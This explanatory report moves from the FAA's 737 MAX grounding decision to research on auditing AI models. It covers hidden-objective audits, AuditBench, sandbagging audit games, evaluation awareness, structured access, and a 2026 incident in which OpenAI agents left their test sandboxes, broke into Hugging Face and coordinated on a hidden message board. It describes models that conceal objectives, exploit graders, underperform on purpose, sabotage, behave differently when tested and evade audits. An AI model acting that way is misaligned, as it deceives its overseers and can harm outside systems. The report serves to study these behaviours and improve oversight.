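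The FAA wanted evidence of a shared cause before it grounded the plane. The other authorities probably did not have better data, but they seem to have decided that two similar crashes of a new model within five months were enough reason to ground it until somebody could explain them.

The crash rate alone supported grounding. ProgramBusiness, using unofficial data, puts the MAX's rate at roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in a million flights would have been about 0.5%. The chance of at least one would have been nearly 10%, so the Lion Air crash alone was much weaker evidence that the MAX was less safe.

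Some FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding because they saw similarities between the crashes, according to CNN reporter Wallace. Other data suggested that the crashes involved different systems. On March 12 an engineer drafted a new risk analysis that put the danger at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. The FAA told Fox Business that it had completed an analysis that day (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the engineer's draft was unfinished and that managers had not reviewed it, because they lacked detailed flight data (Airlinerwatch, 2023).

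Satellite tracking helped settle the matter before anyone had read the second aircraft's flight recorder. Airliners regularly broadcast their position and altitude, and satellites can pick up the signals. Investigators worked overnight to refine this data for the Ethiopian flight. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed FAA officials both flight paths on one screen, and the paths were similar.

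Similar flight paths could not prove that MCAS was responsible, but the wreckage provided more evidence. Investigators had found that the device that moves the wing flaps was in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so this was consistent with an MCAS failure. Boeing's accident investigator, who was at the crash site, joined the call. Bahrami then went to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at 3 p.m.

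The agency defended the delay as "fact-based, data-driven decision making" in its testimony to Congress (FAA (2019)). But the FAA already had evidence that the MAX was unsafe, including its own estimate from December. Waiting for more data does have advantages, since crashes that look alike can have different causes, and grounding an aircraft for the wrong reason could leave the true fault in place. In this case, the wait that began in December ended with 157 deaths, though the three days of waiting in March turned out to do no harm.

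The inspector general found that the FAA's response to both crashes followed its risk assessment process (HSToday). But in 2023, more than four years after the one-in-100 assumption, the inspector general reported that the agency still lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations (Shepardson), which left a gap in that process. The FAA agreed with all seven of the resulting recommendations.

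## A controlled audit: finding a language model's hidden objective with and without internals

Nobody can rerun the certification of the 737 MAX to see whether a fuller description of MCAS would have changed the FAA's decision. Researchers can come close to that experiment with a language model by planting a fault in it, giving it to several teams and varying what each team may see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic, training a model to conceal an objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

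### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. The language model learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has a systematic bias, some answers will score well without being better for the user. The hidden objective in the experiment was to exploit such biases.

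Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy of the model in three similar stages. They trained it on documents describing 52 reward-model biases, then on answers that exploited most of them, and finally on conversations in which it concealed the objective. The copy also exploited biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a set of specific behaviors. After the third stage, it almost never revealed the objective under automated questioning, even when the questioner had been given the objective.

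Anyone could see the copy's habits. It recommended movies, encouraged people to vote, and told one user that July has 31.0 days. An outsider could easily notice these oddities without suspecting a common cause, so the experiment mainly tested whether auditors could find one.

### What four teams can show

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, the black-box team had a one-in-four chance of being that team. Teams also vary in skill, and they can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

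The experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data either. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), it compared access to both with access through an interface alone. A team that searched the training data could find documents describing the biases outright. Real training data probably wouldn't describe a fault so explicitly if the developer hadn't planted it.

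Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can restart from scratch as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the tools for reading internals were key to solving it, which supports the original result. But Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop the agent, so the success rates may be inflated.

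The black-box team might have succeeded with a different technique. In the original experiment, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, 20 samples would have given a 91% chance of at least one clue, if the team's access allowed such prompts. The same technique almost never worked on the public copy.

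Looking inside the copy was more productive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the model recommended a movie, added a needless decimal place or exploited several other biases, which was a good clue that the habits were connected. But it also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers weren't sure that it would have led an auditor to the objective.

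### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A larger comparison was less favorable to internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviors in a language model, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

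| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, though they aren't available in an ordinary chat window. They also needed a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than chat.

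One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to discover the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped. With a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts by chat, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

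These results don't show that the internals held less information. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder turned up features about programming contests, but the agent still asked only generic questions, and a better investigator might have used the clue. The tool for making models more honest often made them report faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

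None of the 13 sets of tools let the agent search the training data or fine-tune the model, so AuditBench compared black-box tools with only part of what full access allows. Later work suggests that the missing access matters. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first found that only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it checked clearly showed the behavior they were supposed to have. A method based on fine-tuning then worked on all seven. The other six are a problem for the benchmark, since an auditor can't fairly be blamed for missing a behavior that hardly appears.

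*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an addition to a model that makes the model report what it has learned. The method succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. Its lead may be smaller, because AuditBench reported 58% for its best black-box tool.

All these rates depend heavily on how the researchers made the models. On the hardest group in AuditBench, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases about race, gender and age in medical models, found that black-box audits succeeded far more often on models that put their bias into words. Faults that arise by accident in normal training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, so *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success with planted behaviors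 may not carry over to natural ones.

### Innocent models and narrow faults

The 2025 experiment didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show whether the successful teams would have wrongly reported one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for such false positives with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' activations as well as their answers. They identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

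The auditors had relied too much on the models' answers, where harmless quirks looked suspicious. Evidence from the activations correctly pointed to one underperformer but also produced false alarms. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of the five right. Both underperformers came from a team trying to fool the auditors, so accidental cases might be easier to spot.

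Audits of behavior work much better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed its results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging obscured the damning examples it had recorded from the other two.

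An outside auditor might have found this harder. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's internal tasks and rarely on unrelated work, and the auditor was an Anthropic researcher who knew what those tasks looked like.

Black-box audits can completely miss a fault that appears only in narrow circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favor a particular party in certain situations. When auditors didn't know which party a model favored, five standard techniques detected nothing, even if the auditors knew what triggered the behavior. Unlike the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, these loyalties have not been mathematically proven undetectable, but auditors could miss both in practice.

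### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Auditors also have to consider whether a model behaves differently because it detects the audit, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests. The ability to detect testing is called evaluation awareness. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, reading its written reasoning, examining its activations, or changing what it is told about the test.

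In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models directly. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They used the AUC, the same measure used for Epic's sepsis model, to score how well each model told tests from real use. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

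This method needs only black-box access, but the choice of questions and transcripts affects the result. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by others. A good score shows only that a model can recognize a test when asked. The model may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, or it may answer dishonestly.

A model's written reasoning can include unprompted remarks that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI cautions that reasoning about oversight may not remain readable as training continues. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

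With white-box access, auditors don't have to rely on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and in every model the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. Anthropic also looks for signs that awareness of being tested affects what a model does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice.

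By this measure, awareness shaped the behavior of Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which takes these figures from Anthropic's system card, criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't correct the audit results without knowing the direction of the error.

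Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

### How awareness changes behavior

An experimenter can measure the effect by telling a model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but the drop is large enough that a tester who saw only the 7% could badly underestimate how often the model cheats.

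Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A wrong explanation had the opposite effect from a correct one. The models seem to have been responding to what they thought the testers wanted.

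The two findings come from different models, tasks and wording, so they don't conflict. They show that a single awareness score is not enough to adjust a safety result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

Passing an audit can be much weaker evidence of safety if models can tell when they are being audited. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, an audit catches 90% of the unsafe ones, and safe models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 1%. If unsafe models recognize 80% of audits and behave well in those, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. For this reason, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment after the model had said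 too often that it was being tested.

Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, and the developer has the best materials for it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code from deployed systems. The auditor's score on a measure of how closely audits resemble real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often the audited models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the audits could still be distinguished from real use.

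### Which access answered which question

Black-box access was often enough to show that a behavior existed, and in AuditBench it did this better than the white-box tools. It worked mostly on models that showed the behavior fairly often or revealed it in their responses. For narrow or well-hidden behaviors, auditors needed to know where to look, and the developer is the most likely source of that information.

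Auditors could not establish how often the model would misbehave in real use from any kind of access to the model alone. AuditBench's percentages are the auditors' success rates and don't measure how often models fail. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real work because OpenAI has records of both.

Internals and training data were most useful for finding the cause of a model's behavior. In the 2025 experiment, they helped auditors trace several odd behaviors to one objective, although searching the training data may account for much of that success.

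The evidence on repairs is thinner, but Taylor and colleagues found that removing deliberate underperformance was easier than detecting it. A small amount of further training restored the full abilities of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the models that weren't deliberately underperforming, so the auditors couldn't tell from the improvement alone which ones were. Outsiders can use this fix without first detecting underperformance, but only if the developer lets them train the model.

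## Structured access proposals for frontier models

A developer can let outsiders train or examine a model without giving them a copy. Outsiders send instructions through an interface, the developer's computers carry them out, and only the results come back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user.

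Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse. Developers were debating which parts of their work to publish, and Shevlane argued that selective publication could not separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers had tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They released the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

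A developer that offers a model through an interface can decide who uses it and for what, monitor that use, and cut off access. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way, running it only on servers that users couldn't modify. An auditor could similarly upload a tool for analyzing a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the findings. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* also suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than paying customers have.

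Critics might object that structured access gives developers too much power, since developers currently choose who examines their models. Shevlane answers that someone else can make the access decisions. A government could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, or a neutral body could host many companies' models and decide who may do what with them.

### Which research needs which functions

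In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what an interface for third-party research would have to offer. They examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Type of research | Access it most needs | Papers that relied only on a developer's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: measuring what models can do and how safe they are | Many samples, preferably with fine-tuning and training details | 5 of 15 |
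| Alignment: making models behave as intended | Fine-tuning, sets of related models, training details | 0 of 19 |
| Robustness: resisting attacks and unusual inputs | Output probabilities, gradients, fine-tuning | 1 of 7 |
| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | Reading and changing weights and activations | 0 of 25 |

Most of the papers by company researchers (26 of 37) used models their own organizations had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, and most of the others used open models. The sample leans toward company work because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited them. But the interviews also suggest that access affects what researchers study, since seven of the 12 researchers, all with academic posts, said that it largely determined which projects they took on.

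Open models were not always a good substitute. One researcher wanted to study how models keep track of what a symbol such as *x* stands for, but the largest open models did this too unreliably to be worth analyzing. *Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap between what a lab's employees can use and what outsiders can use may grow.

Missing information also caused errors. One author attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had not been trained that way. A sentence from the developer would have exposed the mistake, which would have been hard to find with more prompts.

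Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API", an interface that would give researchers output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, continued access to old versions, and better information about training. They left out direct access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and the methods for interpreting them were immature. An interface could still offer some indirect access. For example, a researcher could train a classifier on a model's activations without seeing the activations themselves, although one interviewee thought even this would reveal a lot about the model's design.

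Later evidence partly supports proposals for research APIs. In AuditBench, the most successful tools were flexible ways of sampling from a model, which a research API could provide at little risk. But the teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment had the weights and the training data.

### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests are useful. Their argument that serious audits need more has five premises:

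1. Governments rely on audits to assess harm and to explain automated decisions.
2. Black-box tests do both badly. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, can't tell whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request, and can't trust a model's account of its own reasoning.
3. White-box access finds more failures. Gradients show which changes to an input push the model toward a forbidden answer, so auditors can search instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed.
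4. Outside-the-box information shows auditors where to look. It also lets them trace a fault to a particular dataset or decision.
5. Developers can give auditors both kinds of access without much extra risk of a leak.

They conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access.

The evidence that deeper access helps outsiders is best for white-box attacks. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find harmful prompts for an open model, then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. This shows that gradients help, but also that outsiders can get part of the benefit without the developer's permission. The evidence for fine-tuning access is good too, since several research groups have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a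 few harmful examples.

The case for interpretability is weaker, as the AuditBench results suggest.

### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from outside, was unimpressed by the paper. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she answers its five criticisms of black-box audits.

| Criticism of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can test too few inputs | Auditors can use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
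| Auditors can't study a system's parts separately | An audit has to establish whether something is wrong, not where |
| A system can pass the tests and still reason badly | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations are unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The results give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also made them would have a conflict of interest |

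O'Neil is right about many systems already in use. The Michigan researchers judged Epic's sepsis model in much this way, using hospital records without access to the model's weights. The method works when failures are common and someone has recorded the outcomes.

O'Neil's approach also needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. The data come from the companies, sometimes because a regulator insists, and Casper and colleagues class data on how a system has been used as outside-the-box information. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

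Historical data can't help with a model that nobody has used yet. They are also a poor guide to very rare disasters, since waiting for enough cases would mean letting the disasters happen. Casper and colleagues have the better argument in both situations.

Consistently passing tests is also little reassurance if the tests don't resemble real use, as with Volkswagen's diesels. The real-world data O'Neil prefers would have helped the regulators in that case, but they didn't have any.

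Keeping audits separate from repairs is sensible, but an auditor may need to know what caused a failure to judge how far it extends, as with the Volkswagen Jetta's emissions. Some people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may also have a legal right to an explanation, which testing outcomes can't provide.

Researchers who read Volkswagen's firmware explained exactly how it detected a test, so calling explanations nonsense is too strong for ordinary software. O'Neil's skepticism is closer to the truth for language models.

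### Access, information and time

Casper and colleagues focus on what auditors can see and do. Charnock and colleagues also consider how much time auditors have, and treat model access, information about the model, and time as separate dimensions that affect how useful the others are. An evaluator with a week can't read hundreds of pages of internal reports, so disclosing them helps little. Access to output probabilities can save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples to get a precise result. But extra documents won't make up for missing white-box access if the fault is a well-hidden backdoor.

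They combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including chains of thought and versions that don't refuse requests | Output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward any objective |
| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests | How the developer ran its internal tests | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports |
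| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues count some fine-tuning as gray-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

The levels are meant to clarify a requirement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter requires "adequate access" for evaluation teams, including access to activations, gradients and model versions with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate". It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

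According to Charnock and colleagues, the code recognizes three standards of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Their reading is reasonable but unofficial, and they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. Since the code names activations and gradients, a regulator could argue that parts of AL3 are already appropriate for a high-risk model.

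Evaluators have sometimes received less than even AL1 calls for. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the four working weeks in the code's example. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognized that it was being tested. Investigating this properly could require new tests, and evaluators with so little time can usually run only existing ones.

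The paper is inconsistent about time at AL1. It says that evaluators at this level have too little time to design their own tests, but gives them the same 20-day minimum that it elsewhere treats as enough.

The code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must describe the access that any outside evaluators received, so at least the regulator should learn how much time they had.

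### What an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The levels apply to a whole company because an audit can be accurate about the main product but miss a riskier model that the company uses internally. The dates and costs in the table are the group's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Cost |
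|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company says | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Gray-box access, internal records and staff interviews, for months | That unchecked areas resemble checked ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and the right to examine anything, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Possibly several million dollars a year |
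| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 | Possibly several million dollars a year |

The two highest levels were not feasible when the paper appeared, and the dates given for reaching them assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them.

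On this scale, the FAA's review of MCAS was in one respect close to AAL-1, because the agency relied on Boeing's description of the system. The Volkswagen case fits less well, because a test that the company doesn't expect can sometimes replace a great deal of access. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to deal with deliberate deception, but the West Virginia team exposed Volkswagen's by testing three cars with no internal access.

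### One claim at four levels

A developer's claim that its model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and refuses to use it. To test for the ability, auditors need a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a test for GPT-5. Biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

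Suppose that auditors at AAL-1 make 600 varied attempts with this version and the experts see no serious help. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three puts the success rate for attempts of this kind below 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would still give a person who tried 200 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditors can say that a few weeks of standard tests found no serious help from the versions they received, but they can't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming or that a cleverer approach would have worked.

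AAL-2 lets outsiders fine-tune the model to try to bring out a hidden ability, and use its internals to look for signs of underperformance. They can also repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the public is getting the model they examined. If none of these checks turns up a problem, they can conclude that this model shows no sign of the ability even after further training, and that the developer's results were accurate where they checked. A version made for one customer could still behave differently.

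With AAL-3 access, auditors would see every model the company disclosed and could search the training data for material on dangerous biology. They would also have records of how the company used its computing power, and should be able to detect a large secret training run from them. They could then extend the conclusion to all the company's major models, and would expect to notice if an update changed it.

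An AAL-4 audit might persuade someone who thinks the company is lying, such as a rival government. Hardware checks and surprise inspections would make it very hard to hide even a fairly small training run.

Even then, "cannot" would be too strong, because someone might invent a better way the next day to draw out the ability. The higher levels reduce doubts about the company more than doubts about the model. Auditors could disprove the claim at AAL-1 by finding a single answer that experts judge to be serious help.

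### Testing a model without taking it away

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an interface that lets auditors run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. In one version, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model with mock data. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model.

It is hard to decide what the interface may send back. A small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but a table of weights multiplied by activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They describe designing a flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

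A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and lets others verify which program it is running. A developer can load a model into the enclave and an auditor can submit questions without either seeing what the other supplied. This would make it harder for the developer to recognize the auditor's queries and change the answers.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

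Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could use one to show that a published test score came from a particular model. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. A proof of this kind also can't show that the test was any good. Volkswagen could have proved that its laboratory emissions results were accurate, even though its cars emitted far more on the road.

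### Protection for people who test in good faith

Outside testers also need to know that the developer won't punish them for what they find. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that protects people who meet certain conditions. Developers that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's account.

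In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully use confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

The promise appears in a part of the code about models already on the market, and it covers evaluators the developer selects under its published criteria. Researchers the developer turned down and people testing an unreleased model may have no protection.

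OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts show what testers of unreleased models might agree to. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and results from models not yet public counted as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and groups including METR and Apollo Research have published after such a review. But the excerpts set no deadline for approval, so a critical report could in principle be published too late to affect a release.

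Brundage and colleagues want governments as well as developers to create safe harbors, but only for auditors who follow good practice, so that careless ones remain liable. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access program with an independent mediator. Safe harbors would still let a developer avoid its critics by not selecting them, a problem the mediator would address.

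### How far security justifies refusal

The security objection is serious because a company can't take back a stolen model. Bucknall and Trager point out that even modest disclosures can help competitors, since the size of a successful model gives them a target. They propose giving sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, and only as much as each project needs. Those researchers might be unable to publish some of their results.

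Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, rules that limit each evaluator to the information a task requires, and supervised rooms for reading documents. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* also recommends time limits on access and provides a matrix for weighing types of access against their risks.

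Casper and colleagues argue that such measures can make the risk of a leak comparable to risks that companies already accept. This is plausible for remote access that never exposes the weights, but less certain for auditors working on site. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt that, without new laws, companies could hold outsiders to security rules as firmly as they hold employees. A financial auditor who leaks a client's secrets can face professional sanctions, but frontier AI auditing still lacks the accreditation system that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

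Charnock and colleagues think leading companies can already provide AL2 access, and that seems right for most of what AL2 includes. Unfiltered fine-tuning carries the greatest risk, because an evaluator could use it to remove a model's safeguards.

Security is a poor reason to refuse evaluators more time, because extending their access from one week to four doesn't require sharing any new kind of secret. A longer evaluation does take up staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change before the evaluation ends. A developer may reasonably weigh these drawbacks, but they are mostly practical and commercial.

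## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation on the developer's terms

Most proposals for deeper access concern planned tests of a model, but in July 2026 outsiders needed access to find out why something had gone wrong. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, using software tools and taking many steps without human help, and were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments. Instead, they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

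OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their work had much the same purpose as an air accident investigation, but they could examine only what OpenAI agreed to provide, whereas aviation investigators control the wreckage and flight recorders by law.

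### Three people, six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the models' behavior.

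OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13, which is closer to what the team examined, since the team saw only one transcript from before July 6. The agreement did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

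About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The team could not query the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented the team from rerunning the model with slightly different instructions to see what changed its behavior.

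OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The team's private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. One noted removal was information about how the company trained and used the internal model.

### How the evidence grew

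On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, and then about 200 more. It also supplied the contents of an unauthorized message board the agents had used to communicate. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked messages at random and searched them for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could find the author of only three. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but much of the evidence was clearly missing. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

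It then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed it had found the agent behind six more. With one message in the sample unmatched, up to about 5% of all messages could be missing from the transcripts. Some transcripts were also missing parts, so the team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

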